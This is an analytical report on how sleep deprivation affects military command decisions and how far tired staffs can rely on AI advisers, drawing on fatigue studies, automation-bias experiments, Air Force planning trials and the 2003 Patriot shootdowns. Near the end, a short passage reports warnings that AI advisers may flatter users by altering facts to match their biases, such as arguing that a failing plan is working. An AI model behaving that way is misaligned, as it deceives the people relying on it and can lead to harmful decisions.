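Sleep is the only countermeasure here that has returned complex decision-making to normal, but it takes more sleep than a busy staff may want to allow. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a French military research institute in which 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours, then had three hours in bed and, the following night, eight. Each morning they held down a mouse button and released it when a suitable picture appeared. In the easiest version any picture was suitable, while in the hardest the picture had to meet two conditions, one of which reversed an earlier rule.

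After three hours in bed, errors returned to normal on the easiest version of the task but remained high on the versions that required a choice. After eight hours, they returned to normal on every version. A commander who sleeps from eleven until two might therefore pass a simple alertness check and still make poor decisions in the morning.

Schlitter and colleagues also fitted the drift-diffusion model described earlier. In the hardest version of the task, people gathered evidence more slowly after the sleepless night and had not recovered after the short night. After the short night they also required less evidence before responding, and both changes reduce accuracy. The study had no rested comparison group, and each version had only 16 trials a day. According to the abstract, reaction time recovered after the short night, but the detailed results show that it did not.

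Naps appear to recover a modest part of the loss. In *Effects of Napping on Cognitive and Physical Performance*, 24 elite kung-fu athletes scored 24.0 for decision accuracy after normal sleep and 18.4 after none. The reported benefit of a nap is one point, from 21.2 to 22.2, but this comparison seems to average over both conditions, since 21.2 is exactly halfway between the rested and sleepless scores. If the nap did nothing for rested athletes, sleepless ones gained about two points, or just over a third of what they had lost. The benefit may be larger or smaller for an hour's planning, because the athletes were making sporting decisions that took less than a second.

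Caffeine improves alertness more than judgement. Rabat and colleagues report that 200 to 250 mg, roughly two cups of coffee, reliably improves the performance of sleepy or mentally fatigued soldiers, and in wartime research its effects lasted several hours. But in an experiment by Harrison and Horne on memory for recent events, even 350 mg only slightly reduced the errors that sleep loss caused, and it didn't help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

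Modafinil, a prescription stimulant that some American and French military pilots may use, maintains performance about as well as caffeine, but its particular danger for a commander is overconfidence. In one experiment in Harrison and Horne's review, sleep-deprived people who took 300 mg overestimated their performance, while those who took a placebo or an amphetamine judged their decline realistically.

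Watch schedules address fatigue earlier, by giving people time to sleep before it becomes severe. The US Navy is developing a system that collects sleep data from sailors' wearable devices and passes it to the software that plans their watches. Rabat and colleagues describe a 2023 trial with 244 sailors in which only about 30% of the devices transferred their data on an average day. A later version worked much better technically, but no results yet show that the system improves sleep or decisions. Time off doesn't guarantee sleep. One artillery team's leader had 34 hours between sessions but slept for only one hour on the night before the second.

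### Handing over to a rested team

A staff that works in shifts can avoid much of this, but each change of shift is a chance to lose information. The sleep-loss studies above measured several abilities that a good handover requires, though not how much information a command team loses during one. Harrison and Horne found that sleepless people could still recognise what had happened but had trouble remembering when. In another experiment in their review, pairs of people who stayed awake for up to 64 hours tried to describe map routes to each other over a radio link. As time went on, they volunteered less information and reproduced the routes less successfully. The radio operator in one of the artillery teams increasingly forgot to log who had sent a message.

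Losing the order of events is especially damaging against an adaptive opponent. A report that the enemy moved its submarines north is much less useful to the next team if it omits that the move came an hour after their own side started using decoys, because that timing suggests the enemy was reacting. A timed log that the outgoing team writes as events happen should preserve the order better than a briefing from memory at the end of a night shift.

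Shorter shifts leave people fresher but need more handovers. If each handover lost 10% of the details that nobody had written down, 81% of them would survive a day with two handovers, but only about 66% would survive a day with four. The 10% is made up, and the real figure will depend heavily on how well the teams keep records and how long they overlap. A staff that keeps a good log can use shorter shifts, while one that relies on memory may do better with longer shifts, as long as everyone gets a full night's sleep, or its daytime equivalent, in between.

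## Do tired people rely on AI advice too much or too little?

When no rested team can take over, a tired staff may rely on an AI adviser. The two experiments that most directly test whether exhausted people accept whatever it recommends did not find that they do. In one, military personnel accepted wrong suggestions about as often after a night awake as before it. In the other, nearly all of the sleepless students caught an error that almost half of the rested students missed. But people in both experiments could check a suggestion fairly quickly, whereas checking a proposed plan of attack might take a staff hours.

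### Searching the seabed after a night awake

Smith and colleagues tested active-duty personnel whose job includes looking for threats on the sea floor. Forty-one took part, and the analysis covers the 36 who had verifiably stayed awake throughout. They scrolled through sonar images containing five objects of the main target type and five of other types, among rocks, fish traps and wrecks. An automated aid drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as a main target. Participants accepted or rejected each circle, marked the object, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its exact accuracy is secret, but it stayed the same in every session.

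Each person completed four sessions, at 7 am, 6 pm, about half past midnight and 7 am the next day. They did one of the first two without the aid and the other three with it. They could not nap or have caffeine. By the last session, the average score on the SAFTE fatigue model had fallen from more than 80 out of 100 on the first day to 58.

| With the aid | First day | After midnight | Next morning |
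|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong cues accepted (misuse) | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected (disuse) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Detection held steady and people used the aid in much the same way all night, but they became worse at judging which of their detections to doubt. Their metacognitive sensitivity fell from about 0.75 to 0.70 by the next morning. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct detection has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen false alarm from the same person, counting ties as half. The decline was mainly due to people becoming more confident in their false alarms, from an average of 2.11 to 2.46, while their confidence in correct detections hardly changed.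 The decline is small, but the navy uses confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or neutralise an object, so misplaced confidence can waste scarce equipment.

The evidence that confidence judgements got worse is moderate. The data were about five times more likely if metacognitive sensitivity had changed by the last session than if it hadn't. For a change in trust, the ratio was about 25. But people who trusted the aid less didn't reject more of its cues, so a trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

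Accuracy was steady but far from perfect, even allowing for scoring that exaggerated the errors. The reported false-alarm rate was 82% on the first day and 73% in both later sessions. These rates are inflated because marking a piece of debris as a target counted as a false alarm, but scrolling past it earned no credit.

### Why the study can't show that the aid helped

It is tempting to conclude that the aid protected tired people from making more mistakes. To test that, we would need to compare the change in aided performance with the change in unaided performance:

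protection = (aided, tired − aided, alert) − (unaided, tired − unaided, alert)

In a study by Smith and colleagues, people using the aid found 79% of targets when alert and 78.3% when tired the next morning. Alert people without the aid found 78.7%. The study did not test tired people without the aid, so we don't know how much it helped them. The aid prevented a fall of about 13 percentage points if they would have found only 65% of targets without it, but almost no decline if they would have found 78%.

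The second possibility looks more likely. The aid did not affect detection when people were alert, and in an earlier study, personnel who were awake for a similar time also kept up their performance on this task without an aid. Smith and colleagues therefore credit training and experience rather than the aid. They did not run the missing session because these specialists were available only for a short time.

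The fall in trust is also hard to attribute to fatigue alone. By the last session people were more tired, but they had also used an imperfect aid for several hours and seen many of its mistakes. Smith and colleagues lean towards fatigue, partly because ratings of familiarity with the aid didn't change. That is weak evidence, since someone can learn that an aid is unreliable without feeling more familiar with it. Adding a group that used the aid three times over three days, sleeping normally in between, would help separate the effects of fatigue and experience.

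### Sleepless students who checked more carefully

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examines how people's use of an aid depends on how much it automates and on their experience with it. The same researchers had published an experiment on decision aids and sleep loss a year earlier, and the result surprised them.

In that experiment, 32 engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, they had to find the cause and order the right repair while also doing two smaller tasks. An aid diagnosed each fault, and for half the students it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The students could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs. The researchers had told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check.

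Every student worked one session from 10 am to 2 pm and another from 4 am to 8 am, after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. Across the two sessions, the aid diagnosed the first 36 faults correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session.

Seven of the 16 students who met this error during the day accepted the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 who met it at night did. The sleepless students had also checked correct diagnoses more thoroughly. They looked at 97% of the relevant readings at night, compared with 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds rather than 19.6 before ordering a repair.

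The difference in errors is large but fragile. An exact test on the counts of seven and one gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would have been about 0.08 if one fewer daytime student had accepted the wrong diagnosis. But the difference in checking supports the result, because it comes from many faults rather than one. Daytime students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 61.5% of the relevant readings for that fault, while those who caught the error had checked all of them.

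Unlike the Navy study, this one included unaided work at night. While they had the aid, students with the more automated version diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day. When it was withdrawn for the last block, they had more trouble working by hand at night than by day. Students whose aid only gave diagnoses didn't have this extra trouble. If command staffs are similar, losing an adviser at night could be especially damaging if it had been carrying out the work as well as analysing it.

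The extra care also had drawbacks, as the students reported more effort at night and were slower to confirm a communication link, one of the smaller tasks.

### When tired people check more, and when they check less

The Berlin result conflicts with common advice in medicine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review for clinicians, warns that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. The students more or less met all three conditions but still caught the error.

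One explanation is that tired people protect what they see as their main task and neglect the rest. The students' main task was diagnosing faults, which included checking, so their checking improved while their performance on the communication link got worse. A staff officer may see checking the adviser as a side task that competes with briefing the commander and answering messages, and so would check less when tired.

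The price of a check probably matters too. A person who weighs costs and benefits would check when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > effort of checking

Fatigue may lead an officer to skip long checks of an AI's advice but keep making quick ones. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error loses 100 points. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points. Suppose also that fatigue doubles the effort of every task. Glancing at some gauges takes 1 point of effort in the morning and 2 at night, so it is still worth doing. Reviewing a plan takes 3 points in the morning and 6 at night, so a tired officer skips it. These figures are invented, but the pattern fits the finding by Wiehler and colleagues that a day of hard mental work shifts people towards options that need less effort.

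This calculation explains why a tired person might keep making checks that take little effort, but not why they would make more of them. The students may have known they were impaired and tried to compensate, or they may have checked to stay awake, since the simulation left them with time to spare. Neither reason would lead an officer to check more if they were overloaded or felt fine because of a stimulant.

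A long run of good advice can also make checks seem pointless. If the officer comes to believe that the adviser is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth 0.8 points in the example above, and even the glance at the gauges no longer seems worthwhile. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that people's minds also wander more the longer they work. In one simulator study, pilots with more automation and nothing to do tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. An officer who saves an hour of analysis by using an adviser may therefore not use that hour to think better about the enemy.

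### How reliable does an aid need to be?

A decision aid can be worse than none if its reliability is below about 70 to 75%, according to research cited by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Its advice can do harm even though people are free to ignore it, because they don't always ignore it when they should and because considering it takes time.

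A simple model shows where a threshold could come from. Suppose a person is right 85% of the time alone and defers to the aid in a random 30% of cases. With an aid that is right 65% of the time, their combined accuracy is

0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 65% = 79%

which is worse than working alone. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, it is 86.5%. The break-even point in this model is the person's own accuracy. If fatigue cut that from 85% to 65%, an aid that was right 70% of the time would go from harmful to slightly helpful. The figure of 70 to 75% is therefore better treated as a warning than as a standard for every user at every hour. It also doesn't transfer easily to plans, because a staff that is choosing among many possible courses of action could benefit from an adviser that is right only half the time, if the staff can recognise a good plan when it sees one.

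Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 36 students judged whether shapes looked more like circles or ellipses. An aid that was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, made them slower than having no aid. An aid that was right 82% of the time didn't make them reliably faster. The researchers excluded four students who were usually wrong on hard shapes when the better aid was wrong, reasoning that they weren't engaging with the task, but these may have been the students who trusted the aid most.

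People also misjudge how reliable an aid is. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time, but the researchers told different groups that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The groups told 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, and the group told 90% came closest to the true figure. This is probably because people expect machines to be perfect, so they give each error too much weight. Errors on easy cases seem to reduce reliance the most. In a study that Smith and colleagues cite, people relied less on an aid that made mistakes on obvious targets, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones.

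High reliability leads people to rely on a system too much. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand, so making an adviser less reliable does not eliminate complacency.

### False alarms and time pressure

When threats are rare, an aid with high overall reliability can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose an aid flags 90% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones, and 10 contacts in 1,000 are hostile. It flags 9 hostile contacts and 99 harmless ones, so only 9 of its 108 alarms (about 8%) are real. An officer who starts to ignore the alarms is responding sensibly to what they have seen, but will sooner or later ignore a real attack. In a simulated drone task that Smith and colleagues cite, people responded more slowly and less accurately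 to alerts from a system with many false alarms.

The kind of false alarm an aid gives, as well as the number, affects how well people work with it. In a luggage-screening experiment, people found more threats when the aid's false alarms were on objects that looked nothing like a weapon. Perhaps such mistakes are easy to dismiss and remind people to keep looking. This can be consistent with the finding that obvious errors reduce reliance, since people may find more threats because they rely on the aid less.

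People rely more on the aid under time pressure. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which advice offset some of the harm from hurrying, but people with the aid still did worse than the aid alone. They must have overruled the advice too often, or in the wrong cases. People who are more confident in themselves than in the aid tend to ignore it, especially in familiar situations. That could be a particular problem with experienced officers, although their confidence will often be justified.

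### Does experience with AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on advice in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After each judgment, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation, which could be right or wrong, came from either a human analyst or an AI, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

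People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse at using an AI adviser before further training makes them better. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's reliance would change this way as they learned. The group with the most knowledge and experience also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered the questions on AI correctly.

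Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all cases, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

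Training in the use of AI may explain the difference, but so may skill at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did. As calibrated reliance requires, the cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public.

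Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of cases. This figure is hard to trust. The analysis was supposed to include only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But each cadet judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 44% of them. That makes roughly 520 cases in total, and the analysis contains 516, so it seems to include advice that agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received advice that agreed, and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

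Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Neither survey was designed to include tired participants, and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

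### Blaming the wrong adviser

The Navy personnel searched images, and the cadets and the public classified pictures of aircraft. The Berlin students' work was somewhat closer to a military staff's because they had to gather evidence before acting, but each fault had one correct diagnosis that they could confirm within seconds. A commander often learns whether advice was good only much later, after several decisions have contributed to the result.

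In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 video game players each command a carrier group in a game, dividing five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute, with 30 seconds to enter it, in games of up to seven minutes. They played six games and saw a final score after each.

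Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game players often attacked later in the next one and left their defence unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players were blaming the wrong adviser.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played, and haven't analysed the questionnaires in which players rated and discussed each adviser. Delaying the attack also keeps aircraft in reserve, so some players may have correctly suspected the defence and tried to fix it clumsily. The result also depends on a small number of changes between games, and the "best" strategy was the one that had scored well in this experiment. It is fairly clear, though, that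 people often corrected something that mattered little and left the larger problem alone. These players were rested, and their sessions lasted little more than an hour.

The opponent in this game was scripted. Against an adaptive one, the same mistake should be more likely, because the opponent's own changes also affect the score, as they did in the Libratus match. Suppose a better defence would add 4 points and a later attack only half a point. A player loses by 4, then delays the attack and keeps the same defence. Against a scripted opponent, luck aside, they lose the next game by 3.5 and can see that the delay hardly helped. But if an adaptive opponent happens to switch to an approach that earns it 3 points less, the player loses by only half a point, and the delay seems to have helped a lot. They conclude that the attack adviser was at fault and keep trusting the defence adviser. Playing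 more games averages out luck, but it may not average out the opponent's changes, because the opponent may be responding to what the player changes.

An adaptive opponent can also change how good the advice is. An AI adviser might be right 85% of the time in the morning but only 65% by evening, because the enemy has found tactics that it handles badly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable machine-learning system may keep giving confident answers on cases unlike those it was trained on. An officer's trust that was well calibrated in the morning is then too high by evening, and the adviser's stated confidence may not reflect the drop in accuracy.

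Fatigue probably makes it harder for an officer to notice that an adviser's recommendations started to fail after the enemy changed its approach. In the experiment reported by Washington State University, sleep-deprived people struggled to use feedback after a rule had reversed, and Harrison and Horne found that sleepless people had trouble remembering when things happened. An officer needs both abilities to notice the change. Nobody appears to have tested tired commanders with several advisers and an adaptive enemy. If these findings do combine this way, a tired officer could discard an adviser that is still sound and keep following one that the enemy has learned to beat.

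## How much can a command staff rely on AI analysis during long operations?

If a staff fears that the enemy has learned to beat its AI adviser, it should check the advice more carefully. But armed forces want these advisers largely because they are fast, and checking uses up the time they save. In recent trials, AI tools produced plans far faster than people did, sometimes with fewer mistakes.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

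The most informative trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In each one, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers try the tools in short simulations.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, held in April 2025, in which crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with tools that suggested possible actions. Average decision time fell seven-fold with the tools, which made errors about as often as people did. Crews always used the tools second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed, but hardly all of it.

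In the second experiment, in July 2025, the tools chose weapons for targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports recommendations in under ten seconds, again with accuracy on par with humans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 17 hours to review 6,000 solutions. The tools did rank their suggestions, and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) adds that they often gave reasons for the ranking.

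Some of the battle plans that Air Force AI wrote wouldn't have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general involved in the project describes the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. A tired officer could easily approve a plan like that because everything else about it looks right.

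In one tool, a single flawed algorithm caused roughly two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. Fixing it would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. A commander who receives thirty options from such a tool has fewer than thirty independent choices, because many of the options may fail for the same reason.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the strongest result for AI. The tools had to generate complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's options were valid.

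The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them, and constantly pressed them to hurry. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the humans often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the 97% result had first reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores.

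In May 2026 a larger experiment combined tools for all three tasks. A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said the team had at first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but a week later could complete five or six in that time. This is one participant's estimate, and some of the improvement may have come from the week's practice. The data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) covered the event, and no error rate appears to be public.

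The captain's account also raises doubt about whether AI gives staffs any rest. The team could have used the tool to finish one tasking in ten minutes and had most of the hour free. Instead, it did five or six taskings, so its members had five or six sets of results to judge where they previously had one. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a researcher from the latest experiment, reported in September 2026, as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. The Air Force collected workload data in at least one of the earlier events but has not published figures that would test this claim.

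### A three-minute decision and a digital chief of staff

In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero makes an even larger claim about speed at African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco. He says his team took three minutes in one drill to make a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. The staff used Maven, a Pentagon system that gathers battlefield data and helps identify targets. A human approved the target and ordered the artillery to strike.

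That would be 40 to 60 times faster, but the figure comes from an officer's memory of older methods rather than a measurement. Better communications and more practice could account for part of the change. CBS News doesn't say how long the person who approved the strike spent examining the target, so we can't tell whether they exercised any judgement.

Researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology have tested a "digital chief of staff" for battalion commanders. They compared it with five military experts, who had served for an average of 12 years, in an amphibious assault scenario, according to the Romanian news channel Digi24, citing the South China Morning Post. The system's main job was to identify what the commander most needed to find out. At one point it detected that the enemy's reserves were unaccounted for and recommended sending scouts, who could uncover an ambush.

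The headline figures are a 43% gain in speed and an accuracy above 90% while the enemy jammed communications. Digi24 describes the first figure inconsistently, both as an advantage over human commanders and as an improvement in the command team's own speed. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* explains that the second figure refers to identifying relevant information; it is easy to misread as the share of good decisions. The result may also depend heavily on who the experts were, since there were only five.

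The system works less well for a commander with no record of past decisions, because it has nothing to compare the current situation with. That could be a problem for the Chinese military. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that the military is losing its experienced commanders to purges just as it turns to AI. Even for a commander with a long record, advice based on past decisions could reinforce old habits that the enemy has already adapted to.

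| Trial | Main reported result | Length | Did the enemy adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2025 | Faster decisions; errors equal to humans' or, for the best tool, fewer | Simulations or problems of about an hour, in two-week events | Not reported |
| Air Force, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in the time of one | Two-week event | Not reported |
| African Lion 2026 | One decision in three minutes | One drill | Not reported |
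| Chinese system | 43% faster; over 90% accuracy on relevant information | Not reported | Not reported |

These trials make it very likely that AI can shorten planning, but they provide almost no evidence about the second night of an operation, when the people reading the plans have slept badly and the enemy has had time to study how the staff responds.

### What the AI missed in Global 21

The Naval War College's game Global 21, with its nine 20-hour days, comes closer to a long operation. People made the decisions for both sides, so the enemy could respond to events, though it was not an AI. Compton and colleagues describe how analysts fed game records into an AI system called MAGE during play and compared its findings with those human analysts had reached separately. The analysts also tried several language models.

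The AI tools were good at describing the game but unreliable at identifying which decisions had mattered. A tool might record that a ship had sunk without noting that the fleet had lost its only means of doing something important. Often a decision mattered only several turns later, or only in combination with the enemy's response. The tools' summaries could therefore each be accurate but together give a misleading account of the battle.

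Trouble judging what matters is a serious weakness in an AI that advises a tired staff, because Harrison and Horne's sleep-deprived players also put effort into things that hardly mattered. Such an AI might summarize the situation clearly and still leave the staff just as likely to work on the wrong problem.

The records were part of the problem. Different people referred to the same ship by hull number, abbreviation or name, and information about a single decision could be spread over a slide, a spreadsheet and someone's notes. Compton and colleagues recommend giving every unit one identifier and keeping a timed record of each decision, with its reasons and its outcome. A command staff could do the same in the log it keeps for handovers.

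The Air Force findings apply only to the tools and data used, on a secure network. The published results don't include a score for the AI or for the human analysts, so we can't tell how large the gap between them was. The tools also served the people analysing the game rather than the staffs playing it. Newer models may be much better at this kind of judgement, but the Air Force results don't show that they are. A valid plan for hitting a target can still waste missiles if the target doesn't matter.

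In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, reports a different weakness. He says that large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space and so aren't good for developing courses of action. The Air Force's 97% came from a purpose-built tool working from data its makers had carefully prepared, and a staff shouldn't assume that a general-purpose chatbot will do as well.

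### The checking burden

Checking an AI adviser's recommendations can quickly use up an officer's time. For example, if the adviser made 40 recommendations an hour and the officer needed 90 seconds to check each one, checking would fill the entire hour and leave no time to think about what the enemy is doing.

If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, two bad ones arrive every hour. The number that get through is

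missed errors per hour = recommendations × share wrong × share of errors not caught

Suppose an AI adviser makes 40 recommendations an hour and 5% of them are wrong, which is two errors an hour. An alert officer who catches 90% of the errors misses 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. If fatigue lowers the share caught to 60%, the officer misses 0.8 an hour, or one every 75 minutes. Four times as many bad recommendations become orders, even though the adviser is as accurate as before.

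The officer could protect accuracy by slowing down, as tired people often do when nobody is hurrying them. But at two minutes a check, the officer gets through only 30 of the 40 recommendations each hour. If the other ten go ahead unchecked, an average of 0.65 errors an hour are missed (0.15 from the checked recommendations and 0.5 from the rest), which is hardly better than the 0.8 from careless checking. If the ten wait instead, the backlog grows by ten every hour.

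Making the adviser more accurate helps, but less than expected if people stop looking for errors because they are rare. Suppose only 1% of the recommendations are wrong, and the officer, after hours of good advice, catches just 10% of the errors. About 0.36 errors an hour then get through, which is more than an alert officer missed when the adviser was wrong five times as often.

### Patriot in 2003

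During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews approved mistakes made by the Patriot air-defence system. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can engage them largely automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

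The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that, in the first incident, Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not respond, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also had little access to the wider air picture because its communications equipment was still in transit.

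The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on recognising false alarms. It also thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A US Defense Science Board task force reached a similar view of the whole system in 2005. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which suited a defence against heavy missile attacks. But in this war, Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one flight in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training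 to support this.

These incidents are good evidence that a human can approve a shot without anyone having judged it. They don't show much about fatigue, which the British board didn't list as a contributory factor. Sleep would not have given the crew more than a minute to decide, better training or the missing data, so a rested crew might well have fired too. A modern staff with three minutes to approve an AI's target could face some of the same problems.

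### Does AI relieve a tired staff or get its approval too easily?

Military Times reports that US defence leaders expect future wars against strong opponents to involve long operations and sustained mental demands. One argument for using AI to relieve tired staffs is that fatigue doesn't make it forget briefings. The September 2025 experiment even seems to support accepting AI advice without checking it, since 3% of the best tool's options were invalid, compared with 52% when people did the planning.

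That argument is stronger than critics of automation sometimes admit. Human approval adds little if the person approving would have produced a worse plan, and a staff's plans probably get worse as it tires. But the 48% came from people whom the organisers deliberately tested outside their training. A rested staff should do much better on familiar problems, and a tool may do much worse without specially prepared data.

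A "valid" plan is one that could work, not necessarily the best response to this enemy. An adaptive opponent that learned which valid plans a tool tends to recommend could prepare for them. Staffs that all use the same tool may also repeat its mistakes, whereas one officer's mistake may not spread to others who plan differently.

The opposite fear, that tired people will approve anything, also goes beyond the evidence. Neither the sleepless Navy personnel nor the Berlin students did so. The risk looks much greater when the staff does not have time to check the AI's analysis, or when nobody present has the knowledge to do it. One sergeant in the July 2025 experiment told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons, so he would presumably also struggle to spot an AI's mistake about them.

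It is reasonable for a command staff to rely heavily on AI to retrieve information, calculate fuel and timing, and list options whose feasibility someone can quickly confirm. The staff has much less reason to rely on AI to decide which development matters or whether the enemy has changed its approach. These are also the judgements that sleep loss impairs, so a tired staff will want more help with them but be less able to tell whether that help is good.

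Some AI advisers may make fatigue-related errors worse by agreeing with their users. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the Chinese military's newspaper called it a "severe threat" that AI models might alter facts to match a user's biases. A sleep-deprived commander clinging to a failing plan might ask such a model whether the plan is working and get a well-reasoned argument that it is.

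### Making the checks worth doing

Showing fewer recommendations is the simplest remedy. If the adviser in the invented example showed its top ten each hour instead of all 40, the officer would have six minutes for each and might return to catching 90% of the errors. But the officer would then see only what the software ranks highly. Ranking weapons by range and availability is fairly safe, but ranking developments by importance requires the kind of judgement that the tools in Global 21 lacked. It would be sensible to let staff check a few rejected options at random to see what the ranking leaves out.

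Officers can also write down their own estimate before they see the AI's, then look more closely wherever the two differ. This offers only partial protection, since the people in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test also answered first and some still switched to wrong advice. A staff also can't do this for everything. If people need about 19 minutes to develop an option and the AI needs one minute, planning everything twice loses most of the time the AI saves.

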